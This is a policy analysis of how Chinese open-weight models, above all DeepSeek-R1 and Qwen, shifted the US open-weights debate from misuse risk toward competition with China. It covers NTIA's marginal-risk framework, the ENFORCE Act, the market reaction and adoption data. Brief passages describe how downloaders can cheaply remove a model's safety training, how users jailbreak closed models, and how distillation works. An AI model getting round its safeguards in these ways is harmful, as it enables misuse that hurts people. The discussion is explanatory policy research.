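# How DeepSeek and Qwen turned the US open-weights debate toward competition with China

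## Open-weight models and the argument about misuse before 2025

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Until the end of 2024, Americans argued about such releases mainly in terms of misuse, or how much a published model helps people do harm, such as breaking into computers or making a biological weapon. Chinese developers then released strong open-weight models of their own, above all Alibaba's Qwen family and DeepSeek-R1, from a startup in Hangzhou. Much of the American argument shifted to national competition over whose open models the rest of the world will build on, but both sides still use the terms of the misuse argument.

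### What a downloader gets

A language model computes its output from a prompt through a very large number of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. During training, a program runs the model on huge quantities of text and adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, has about 70 billion weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of training the Llama 2 series at around $6 million at the cloud prices of the time, while copying the finished file costs almost nothing.

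Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines, which matters to a hospital or bank that isn't allowed to send its data to an outside company. They can also fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as text in a language it handles badly. They can compress it, merge it with another model and distribute copies of the result. The fullest official account is *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). NTIA notes that customising a model takes far less money, skill and computing power than training one.

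People who download a model usually do not get the training data or the code that produced the weights, which is why the term "open source" is contentious. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. Users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must publish the parameters, the complete training code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Michael Frank, in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, a 2026 Wilson Center essay, says the definition requires the data themselves to be public. This slightly overstates the requirement, since a developer may describe data it cannot share. Even so, *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) calls this level of openness uncommon.

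Strictly speaking, an open-source model comes with information about its training data, code and a permissive licence. An open-weight model needs only downloadable weights, and its licence may forbid some uses. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through a website or an API, which lets other programs send it prompts. People often call open-weight models "open source" too, and Frank defends this looser usage, arguing that most users never need to reproduce a model from scratch.

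### The two facts behind the safety worry

People who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, but a downloader can undo that by training the weights further. NTIA cites an experiment in which Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 for less than $200, without spoiling the model's performance. Filters that run outside the model are even easier to avoid, because the downloader doesn't have to install them.

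The second is that nobody can withdraw a model after its release. A hosting site can delete the file, but people who already have it can keep sharing it. The French company Mistral published its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central party who could take it down. Developers also can't see how a released model is used, because copies on other people's machines don't send them usage logs.

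Closed models can be misused too. Users can get around their refusals with clever prompts ("jailbreaking"), and some developers sell fine-tuning access that customers can use to weaken the safeguards. But the developer of a closed model can monitor how it is used and cut people off. OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-affiliated hackers who were using its models, and that it could not have done so if it had published the weights. But NTIA also took the episode as evidence that such hackers used closed models even though open ones existed.

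### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Neither fact shows how large the harm is. Most writers on the subject came to measure it by marginal risk, which is the risk to society with the release minus the risk without it, given the best alternatives already available.

marginal risk = risk(alternatives + release) − risk(alternatives)

Kapoor and colleagues apply the idea to intentional misuse by comparing open models with closed ones or with older technology such as web search. They use biology to show why the comparison matters. An open model can produce accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but the added risk depends on how much of that information is already on the internet.

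The added risk of releasing an open-weight model depends on what the model is compared with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people set out to plan an attack. Of these, 2 would produce a workable plan with a search engine, 4 with a closed model that refuses most of their requests, 9 with an older open-weight model without its safeguards, and 10 with a new open-weight model. The new release adds 8 workable plans compared with the search engine, 6 compared with the closed model, and 1 compared with the older open model. Two analysts who choose different baselines can therefore both calculate correctly and still disagree about whether the release is reckless or harmless.

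Using the last of those baselines can hide a growing risk. If each release adds one plan to the previous release's total, no single release looks dangerous, but the total keeps rising. NTIA saw the problem and warned that equally unsafe models already in circulation do not make it wise to distribute another. In *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), 18 experts convened by the Carnegie Endowment agreed that release decisions should rest on marginal risk, and left the choice of baseline to further research. The baseline also moves whenever anyone, in any country, publishes a stronger model, which became important after the Chinese releases.

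### From the executive order to the NTIA report

Official policy on open-weight models began in October 2023, when President Biden signed an order on AI. Section 4.6 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), acknowledges that "widely available" weights bring substantial benefits to innovation and substantial security risks. The only risk it names at the outset is the removal of safeguards. The section imposed no restrictions, but it gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to consult the public and report back with recommendations.

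It applied to "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious security risk. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. A model met the definition even if it was released with safeguards, which was sensible because anyone who downloads a model can easily remove them. The order set the questions for the following year's debate, but it is now defunct, according to its entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

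Kapoor and colleagues published their paper in February 2024, while the consultation was under way. They asked what a complete argument about misuse would have to contain, and arrived at six steps:

1. name the threat and the attacker;
2. establish how much risk exists without open models;
3. establish what defences exist;
4. show evidence of added risk;
5. ask how easily defenders could adapt;
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

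They then checked seven published studies against the list, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons. Six were incomplete, so they could not by themselves establish that open models had made society less safe, though the paper notes that this did not make them wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, because attackers had had tools for this for years, the team knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models, and defenders could use the same models to find and patch vulnerabilities. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Anyone could fine-tune an open image model on photographs of a particular person, many such models ran on an ordinary laptop or even a phone,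 and the harm had already happened in several documented incidents.

The paper's favourable verdict on vulnerability discovery applied to the models of early 2024. It depended on the explicit assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not drastically shift the balance between attack and defence. The framework also left out AI takeover scenarios and unforeseen dangers, and it offered no way to weigh risks against benefits. The paper mostly established that evidence was missing, not that the models were safe, though it did put the burden of proof on people who wanted restrictions.

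In July 2024, after receiving 332 public comments, NTIA delivered the report that Biden had asked for. It advised the government not to restrict the publication of weights for the time being, but to build the capacity to do so later if the evidence changed. Officials would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act once a threshold was crossed. The evidence would come partly from tests of closed models, on the theory that open models reach similar capabilities months or years later. NTIA called that interval the "policymaking runway". An appendix gave an example of a possible threshold: if someone with a specialised master's degree could use a model to make a weapon from materials on unrestricted sale, the government should consider restricting either that class of model or the materials. NTIA's fact sheet was more favourable to open weights than the report, and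 presented the recommendations as "in support of" making powerful models' key components widely available (NTIA, 2024).

NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with published weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies and smaller models, and greater than the risk from weights already in circulation. Hardly any risk could pass all three tests on the evidence available in 2024. On biological and similar weapons, NTIA concluded that no current model, open or closed, offered help beyond what the internet already provided, and that nobody knew whether modifying a future open model would be more dangerous than jailbreaking a future closed one. It found the marginal risk of cyberattacks unclear and probably different for each kind of attack. The clear exception was abusive sexual imagery, including of children, where it did find an increased risk.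 But most of the models used to make such imagery were far too small to fall under the executive order's definition, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the main ones, which has 860 million parameters.

NTIA admitted that it could not solve a timing problem behind these gaps. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so proof that a model is too dangerous to release may come only after its release. The agency added that the government lacked the capacity to monitor or respond to many of the risks. It therefore concluded that the evidence did not justify either imposing restrictions or ruling them out.

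China played a small part in the report. The chapter on geopolitics fills about four of some fifty pages and refers to "countries of concern", with China named only in the endnotes. One endnote quotes the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, on leading Chinese laboratories that had used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama to reach similar performance. The concern in the chapter is that foreign states would use American models to avoid the cost of training their own and to get around American controls on chip exports. The same concern motivated the ENFORCE Act, a 2024 bill on export controls for AI, and resurfaced that November after a press report that Chinese military researchers were building on Llama.

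The debate over misuse assumed that the best open models would be American. NTIA wrote that many American open models were ahead of most closed models from other countries. It also already made the case for open models as a means of competition, in a few sentences on their benefits. American open models could draw the world into an American technology ecosystem, and developing countries with access to them might use models from "countries of concern" less, or not at all. But NTIA gave this argument little weight in its recommendations, which depended on evidence of harm.

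### Where the two camps stood at the end of 2024

The safety case against open release was narrower than its opponents tended to suggest. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) granted that open-sourcing had brought large net benefits for most software and AI. They argued that some highly capable models, likely in the near future, might carry risks extreme enough to outweigh those benefits, and that developers should not open-source such models, "at least not initially". They suggested other ways of sharing them, such as giving access to selected outsiders. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported in December 2023 that the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society group, also advised against open release of the most capable models. By July 2024 Seger had signed the Carnegie statement, in which Bateman and colleagues found no compelling evidence that any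 major company had released an open model it clearly should not have, but still asked for "precautionary friction" before the release of some future models. The case for caution was that it is better to wait when a mistake cannot be undone and proof of it comes late. It also depended, less openly, on a small number of mostly Western companies making nearly all the release decisions that mattered, so that persuading or regulating them would be enough.

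The libertarian position held that government should not decide who may publish or run a model, and that the law should punish harmful acts rather than restrict publication, even if publishing weights added a small marginal risk. Not everyone who supplied arguments for this position was a libertarian more generally. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who called the benefits of open AI platforms "overwhelming", and the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who accused lobbyists for some large companies of talking up the danger to obtain licensing rules that would hamper open-source competitors. Kapoor and colleagues observed that the developer of a closed model alone decides what the model may do for everyone who uses it, whereas people who hold the weights can decide for themselves. Some commenters told NTIA that the First Amendment protects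 the sharing of weights, as some courts had held for open-source software. The analogy is imperfect because people write and read source code, but nobody reads weights. Foreign competition came up mainly as a practical objection to controls. NTIA listed among the drawbacks of restriction that the risks would persist whatever the United States did if other countries able to build such models let their developers publish the weights.

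## What DeepSeek and Qwen released, and how the American argument changed

Members of Congress at first cited rivalry with China as a reason to restrict American open-weights models, because the Chinese military could download them too. A few writers had drawn the opposite conclusion by the summer of 2024, and their case became much easier to make after several strong Chinese releases and a steep one-day fall in Nvidia's share price.

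### Keeping American models out of China

In May 2024 Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the ENFORCE Act with another Republican and two Democrats. The Commerce Department could already stop American companies from selling advanced chips to China, but McCaul thought it lacked clear authority over AI systems. The bill would have let the president require Americans to get a licence before exporting a "covered" system, including its weights (AGORA, *ENFORCE Act*, 2024).

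The bill would have covered any system with dangerous capabilities like those in Biden's executive order until the department wrote its own definition. It repeated the order's examples almost word for word. Raja Krishnamoorthi, one of the Democratic sponsors, still focused on misuse, warning in a statement from the House Select Committee on the CCP that the Chinese military could acquire AI systems that would help it attack the United States online.

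It was unclear whether the bill covered open-weight releases. McCaul told the committee that it would allow controls on closed systems without "affecting open-source models", and members approved it 43 to 3, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee* (2024). But the text did not exempt open-source models. The day before the vote, the ACLU (2024) and three other civil-liberties and technology groups had warned in a letter that the department could use the bill to "effectively ban" publishing AI systems online, because posting a model makes it available abroad and so counts as an export. Existing rules exempt "published" software, but only if people can pass it on without restriction. A model whose licence forbids some uses, as Llama's does, might not qualify.

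The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, supported the bill in *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race Against China*, pointing out that it imposed no controls and only confirmed that the department could do so. But the ACLU and its allies were objecting to the power itself. The Biden administration was then considering export limits on closed models. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, told Axios (2024) that these would hurt companies like OpenAI and help open-source companies like Meta to leap ahead. The ENFORCE Act never became law.

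That autumn its supporters got a concrete example. In *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, a Reuters report of 1 November, Pomfret and Pang (2024) described a paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's leading research body. The researchers had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on military dialogues to create ChatBIT. They meant it to gather and process intelligence, and hoped to extend it to planning and command decisions. Meta's licence forbids military use, but Meta can do little to enforce it once someone has downloaded the model.

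The report was much better evidence of what these researchers wanted than of what they had achieved. They used only 100,000 dialogue records and did not explain how they measured performance. Reuters could not confirm what the system could do. The base model was also old. Accounts differ on whether it was Llama 1 or Llama 2, but both came out in 2023.

Even so, McCaul responded that the ENFORCE Act was needed to "keep American AI out of China's hands". This is hard to reconcile with the assurance he had given in May, since Llama is an open-weight model. In the select committee's statement *China Co-opted Meta's AI Platforms for Military Advances* (2024), John Moolenaar, another sponsor, called for a "critical reassessment" of how America protects its technology.

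In the most careful case for restriction, *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?* (2024), the Foundation for American Innovation conceded that the incident itself hardly mattered, because the Llama model in question was weak and Chinese developers had already largely caught up with the GPT-4 generation. The foundation worried about later models. It expected American export controls to leave China short of chips, so the gap between the two countries' best models was "set to widen". Its argument depended on the United States having this lead, which Meta would hand to China overnight if it kept publishing its weights as its models became useful for biological and cyber attacks.

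### Whose models the world relies on

Keegan McBride, a technology-policy researcher, had already made a contrary case in June 2024, in *Open Source AI*, an article for the national-security site Just Security. McBride argued that the world would build its AI on open models, just as it runs much of the internet on open-source software such as Linux and Python. Whoever built and maintained those models would then have influence over everyone else's infrastructure. If Western governments restricted open releases because of safety concerns, McBride argued, Chinese companies would supply the models instead, and "techno-authoritarian" values would come with them. McBride also blamed earlier Western export controls and bans on Chinese equipment for pushing China's technology industry into open source as a way around them.

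A week after the Reuters report, McBride and Dean Ball, who later helped draft the 2025 AI Action Plan, answered the calls for restriction in *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*. They saw no threat in China's use of an early Llama, because China had its own models that matched or beat American ones. They argued that closing American models would not keep them from China either, because Chinese companies could train on a closed model's outputs, a practice known as distillation. They noted that Alibaba's Qwen sometimes identified itself as Claude. In their view, policymakers should be asking whether the world would rely on American AI or on increasingly capable open models from China.

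They did not deny that people could strip the safeguards from open models, and they called the choice between control and innovation a real trade-off. But they offered little evidence for their main premise, that supplying the world's models brings "strategic security advantages".

Ben Brooks and Michelle Fang went further in *US leadership in AI requires open-source diplomacy*, an opinion piece published in The Hill in the weeks before Trump's second inauguration. They wrote that Qwen, DeepSeek and Yi, another Chinese model family, were fast becoming a global standard. They wanted Washington to fund open models to create "lasting dependencies" on American industry, and called the evidence of catastrophic threats from open models "limited". The whole competition argument was therefore in print before most Americans had heard of DeepSeek. Brooks had previously run public policy at Stability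 AI, an open-model developer, so his professional experience was on one side of the debate.

### Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3

On 19 September 2024, Alibaba released Qwen2.5, a family of models in seven sizes, from half a billion parameters, small enough for a phone, to 72 billion. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the largest version performed about as well as the largest Llama 3 model, which was more than five times its size. Epoch AI's *Qwen2.5-72B* broadly supports this. On the research group's index, which combines many benchmarks, the model has the same score as closed models that OpenAI and Google had released in August and September.

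Alibaba released five of the seven sizes under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use, modify and sell a model with few conditions. The 3-billion-parameter version had a research licence, and the 72-billion-parameter version had a separate Alibaba licence. Meinhardt and colleagues describe both as limited to research, but the technical report lists a research licence only for the smaller one. Alibaba kept Qwen2.5-Turbo and Qwen2.5-Plus closed and sold access to them through its cloud business.

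DeepSeek published its V3 model in December. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a network divided into many parts, of which only a few are active for any given token (a word or piece of a word). It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which saves much computation. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts its performance close to that of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best American models. V3 was stronger than both in mathematics and competitive programming, a little behind Claude in software engineering, and behind both on factual questions in English.

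The report also put the training cost at $5.576 million, the number that made DeepSeek famous. That was based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

This figure covers only the final training of V3 and, according to the report, leaves out earlier research and trial runs. It's also an estimate of the cost of renting chips, so it doesn't include what DeepSeek paid for its own cluster of 2,048 chips or for its staff. DeepSeek tuned V3 partly on the outputs of an early R1 model, and the figure leaves out that model's training too.

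Even on those terms, V3 was cheap. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*, a study from Italy's central bank, compares its cost with Stanford's estimates of about $79 million in computing costs for GPT-4 and $170 million for the largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek's figure is its own, while Stanford's are outside estimates, and Taboga notes that later analyses raised doubts about DeepSeek's claims. The Llama 2 series had already cost about as much as V3, but people were surprised by how good a model that budget could now produce.

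The effect of American export controls on this result gives some support to both sides. Nvidia designed the H800 chip for China after Washington restricted sales of the company's best chips there in October 2022. The H800 calculated about as fast as the restricted chip but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek's engineers put much of their effort into working around this slower exchange, scheduling the work so that chips could calculate while data was in transit. They also did much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers, which need less memory. So the controls did not stop a Chinese company from training a leading model, and probably encouraged the efficiency that made it cheap. But Washington banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023, and V3 provides little evidence of how well the tighter rules would work.

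### DeepSeek-R1

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI had previewed o1, the first well-known reasoning model, only four months earlier. DeepSeek (2025) announced that R1 performed "on par" with o1, and Taboga agrees that the two models were broadly equal on mathematical and scientific reasoning.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the accompanying paper, described the method. DeepSeek started from the base version of V3 and gave it questions whose answers a program could check, such as maths problems with a known result. For each question the model produced 16 answers, and the training program compared each one with the rest of its group:

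advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program then adjusts the weights to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Nobody has to write a worked solution. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, this training raised the accuracy of a preliminary version, R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

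R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training. Some of that training was for safety and used 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, appeared in September 2025. Taboga reports that the reinforcement-learning stage cost about $294,000 in computing, in addition to the cost of V3.

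DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in use, and told users they could train other models on its outputs. Meinhardt and colleagues say that V3's original licence had limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use. Llama's terms ban military uses and require a special licence for services with more than 700 million users. R1, the leading Chinese open model, was therefore freer to use than Llama, the leading American one, although R1 was still not open-source in the strict sense.

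R1 was also cheap to run. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Because the weights were public, other companies could host R1 themselves and compete on price.

### The market fall and the first reactions

Investors reacted a week later, on Monday 27 January, when Nvidia's shares fell 17%, the largest one-day loss in market value by any company in American stock-market history. Taboga compares this with what happened in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, another model close to the best American ones.

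| Change in price | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Zhipu AI | n/a | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | n/a | −17.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but the worst losses were among chipmakers in 2025 and at Zhipu and MiniMax, Chinese AI companies that compete directly with Moonshot, in 2026. According to Taboga, this is because R1 seemed to show that a leading model needed far fewer chips, whereas Kimi K3, which Moonshot priced much closer to American models, was one more strong competitor. The figures can't prove this, because companies were reporting earnings during both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also reassessing semiconductor stocks and reacting to renewed fighting between the United States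 and Iran.

If Taboga is right, the January 2025 crash reflected investors' worries about demand for chips and had little to do with open weights or China's influence abroad. Those worries proved unfounded, at least over the following year, as Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

On 26 January the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote on X that DeepSeek's R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment". The next day Trump told House Republicans in Florida that it should be a "wake-up call" for American industry. Neither remark was about whether to publish weights. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called R1 "an impressive model" on X that same day. On 31 January he wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He said this was his personal view and that changing the strategy was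 not the company's highest priority. OpenAI published its gpt-oss open-weight models that August.

Yann LeCun, then at Meta, wrote that people who took R1 as a sign that China was overtaking the United States had misread it, and that the lesson was that open models were overtaking closed ones. This interpretation suited Meta, but it also fitted the facts reasonably well, since DeepSeek had built on published research from many countries and had published its own. Unlike LeCun's interpretation, the Sputnik comparison gave policymakers in Washington a reason to act.

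### Did the argument change?

People often say that DeepSeek changed the American debate over open weights. They could mean that DeepSeek introduced the question of competition, made it the main question, or pushed aside the evidence about misuse.

The question of competition with China came up before DeepSeek released R1. McBride's first article came out seven months before R1. In March 2024, *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute* (Trivedi and Meysenburg, 2024), a submission to NTIA, gave geopolitics its own section, and NTIA's report touched on the competition argument that July. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* cites warnings of "extreme risks" from open models alongside claims about national competitiveness. It was written while California was considering SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of large models.

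R1 made the competition argument easier to believe. In November 2024, a well-informed supporter of export controls could still write that the gap with China was about to widen. Eleven weeks later, anyone could download R1, a Chinese model that rivalled o1.

It is more plausible that competition became the main question, but the evidence is mostly the impressions of people who work on the subject, which are consistent with a large shift but don't measure one. The description of a Lawfare podcast with McBride as a guest calls the "pivot to open source" "swift" after early worries about security. R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* refers to growing "bipartisan recognition" of open-source AI's strategic importance. Ten days after R1, the centre-left think tank Third Way published *Open-Source AI is a National Security Imperative* (2025), a title that would not have suited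 most of the submissions NTIA received.

A proper test would count the arguments people made before and after January 2025, for example in the comments NTIA received in 2024 and those the White House collected in early 2025 for its AI Action Plan. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, and it would be hard to interpret. NTIA asked about the risks and benefits of publishing weights, whereas the White House asked how to sustain American dominance in AI, so the second set of comments would contain more about competition even if nobody had changed their mind. Trump also took office on the day DeepSeek released R1 and revoked Biden's executive order within hours, so some of the change in Washington would have happened without any Chinese model.

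The weakest claim is that competition pushed aside the evidence about misuse. In these articles, advocates of open models produced no new evidence that such models were safe. They mostly argued that restriction did harm its supporters had overlooked, and that harm can outweigh the risk of misuse without reducing it. Third Way still wanted a "balance between innovation and guardrails", and R Street still listed risks for policymakers to reduce. When CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025, it checked how readily they carried out malicious requests as well as how capable and popular they were. Not everyone who made the competition argument wanted more openness. Nine days after R1's release, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut American AI development off from China.

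## How widely Chinese open models are used

The competition argument assumes that people around the world are building on Chinese models. Nobody can count this directly, so researchers count downloads, paid use and written mentions instead. Lambert, who runs one of the main trackers, called all of these measurements "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?* (November 2026). Most of the measurements show Chinese models ahead of other open models, but they provide much less information about how open models compare with closed ones or who is using them.

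### Downloads and derivative models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the website where most developers get open-weight models. Total downloads of Chinese models passed those of American models in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million.

China's lead in downloads depends on Alibaba's Qwen models, which had 942 million. Without them, the Chinese total would be about 208 million, far below the American total. DeepSeek is much better known in Washington but had only 128 million downloads in January 2026.

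Hugging Face counts a download every time a computer requests a model's files. A software team whose automated tests fetch a model 50 times a day adds 50 downloads a day, while a bank that copies a model once and uses it to serve a million customers adds one. Counting this way especially inflates the numbers for small models, and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as everything published by six other developers, including OpenAI and Nvidia. The count also excludes downloads from ModelScope, another site that distributes open models.

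American models do better when compared with others of similar size. Lambert and Brand sorted models into seven size classes, and in May 2026 the most-downloaded model was American in four of them. Two of the four were OpenAI's gpt-oss models and the other two were Llama models from 2024. Lambert and Brand also calculated a "relative adoption metric" for new releases:

relative adoption = downloads of the model after t days / downloads of the 10th-ranked model in its size class after t days

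After 180 days, the larger gpt-oss model had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model of its size had at the same age. DeepSeek V3.2 had fewer downloads than the tenth-ranked model of its size at every age measured. So American companies can still attract users when they release a good open model, although the newer American developers together had about 56 million downloads.

Derivative models are better evidence that people are building on a model, because someone had to fine-tune or adapt the original and upload the result. According to Lambert and Brand, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. The 69% figure covers only the month in which Alibaba released Qwen3.5. They put Qwen's baseline share at 40% or more between May 2025 and March 2026. Their count relies on uploaders to name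 the original model. It excludes derivatives with five or fewer downloads but still includes some spam. Nobody knows how many of the remaining models are in serious use.

A later article in Just Security puts the Chinese share of Hugging Face downloads at 41% over a year, while Lambert and Brand's totals imply about 62% for the year to March 2026. Lambert and Brand excluded image generators and several other kinds of model, which probably explains much of the gap. China is ahead of the United States in both sets of figures.

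### Tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is an American service that passes developers' prompts on to models from many companies and publishes how many tokens each model processes. Token counts show that someone ran a model, while download counts don't. Journalists and officials have quoted several OpenRouter figures from 2026 that look similar but are shares of different totals. Those in the table come from Lambert and Brand; Dataconomy; eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026), citing Bloomberg; Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026), citing a congressional report; and UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup*, citing CNBC.

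| Period | Share | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 72.7% | tokens processed by the ten most-used open models | Lambert and Brand |
| A week in February 2026 | 61% | tokens processed by the ten most-used models of any kind | Dataconomy |
| July 2026 | about 60% | tokens used by American companies | eWeek |
| August 2026 | 60% | token requests from America (counts all open-weight models, most of them Chinese) | Uren |
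| A week ending around 3 December 2026 | 73% | tokens on the platform | UA.News |

Dataconomy describes its 61% as a share of total consumption, but it is a share of the tokens that the top ten models processed (5.3 trillion of 8.7 trillion). eWeek also quotes an estimate that is more useful for the American debate: 63% for the first week of July, up from less than 10% a year earlier. American companies on OpenRouter therefore moved quickly to Chinese models.

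These companies may not be typical. OpenRouter appeals to developers who want to compare models and switch between them, and a firm that buys only from OpenAI has little reason to use it. The congressional report, as Uren quotes it, warns that data from such services could "drastically understate" use of Chinese models because it leaves out models that companies run on their own machines. The data also omits closed models that companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. It isn't clear which omission is larger.

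Cheap models also have a larger share of tokens than of spending. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. At that extreme, Chinese models that processed 75% of the tokens would earn about 9% of the revenue. Gigazine, a Japanese technology site, reported in December 2026 that Google's models had overtaken Anthropic's as the ones OpenRouter's users spend the most on each day. So American companies held the top two places by spending while Chinese models processed nearly three quarters of the tokens. UA.News reports that the number of paid tokens on OpenRouter grew 44-fold between January and November 2026, while spending grew 7.6-fold.

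OpenRouter's users also switch models quickly. Among the top open models, DeepSeek's share of tokens fell from 75.6% in June 2025 to 31.1% in January 2026. The phone maker Xiaomi released a model in December 2025 and had 27.2% by January. Llama's share fell from 37.4% to zero in about seven months.

Broader measures show much less use of Chinese models. Fortune (2026) cites data from Ramp, a company that tracks its business customers' spending, showing that 6.1% of businesses that paid for AI in July 2026 paid for platforms that serve open and Chinese models. This figure overstates Chinese use in one respect, because these platforms also serve American open models, but it leaves out companies that run models themselves. Among ordinary users, American products are far ahead. UA.News cites an analysis by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, in which American models received more than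 90% of the traffic to American and Chinese AI websites in August 2025 and accounted for 81% of app downloads in the third quarter of 2026.

Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* that Chinese models went from 1% of "global AI workloads" in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025. Nobody has a count of the world's AI workloads, and these figures look like shares of OpenRouter's traffic.

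### Use in scientific papers

Scientists normally have to name the models they used, so their papers are a better record of model use than most companies leave. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, August 2026) was the first systematic study of which models scientists choose, based on the full text of 21 million articles.

Dunivin first searched the articles for the names of 98 model families. Some names, such as "Gemini" and "Falcon", have other meanings, so a classifier checked whether each passage was about the language model. A second classifier separated papers that used the model from papers that only mentioned it. A third removed disclosures of AI use for tasks such as preparing the manuscript. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. In tests, the second classifier agreed 89% of the time with its training labels, which a DeepSeek model had written.

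About 40% of the papers used a single model family. Dunivin treats these papers as the best evidence of which models researchers prefer, because a paper that compares many models will include the popular ones regardless of preference. The table gives the share of papers that used each family in the first half of 2026.

| Model family | Papers using one family | Papers using several |
|---|---|---|
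| GPT | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| Gemini | 6.2% | 32.9% |
| Claude | 4.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Mistral | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| Any open-weight family | 44.0% | 87.2% |

In 2023, GPT models accounted for 80.9% of the papers that used a single model family. Much of the share they later lost went to Qwen. Llama's share of these papers peaked at 12.0% in 2025 and then declined. Among papers that used several families, the share using Llama fell from 58.7% in 2024 to 41.3%. In 2026, Chinese models accounted for 60.5% of the single-family papers that used open-weight models, and about 27% of all single-family papers.

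Dunivin then asked who was choosing them, using the 48,129 single-family papers for which the country of the first or last author's institution was known. After adjusting for date and research field, Dunivin estimated the probability that a paper used a Chinese open-weight model:

| First or last author | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At a Chinese institution | 2.2% | 37.1% |
| Chinese name, no known Chinese institution | 0.6% | 15.4% |
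| No China link found | 0.3% | 9.2% |

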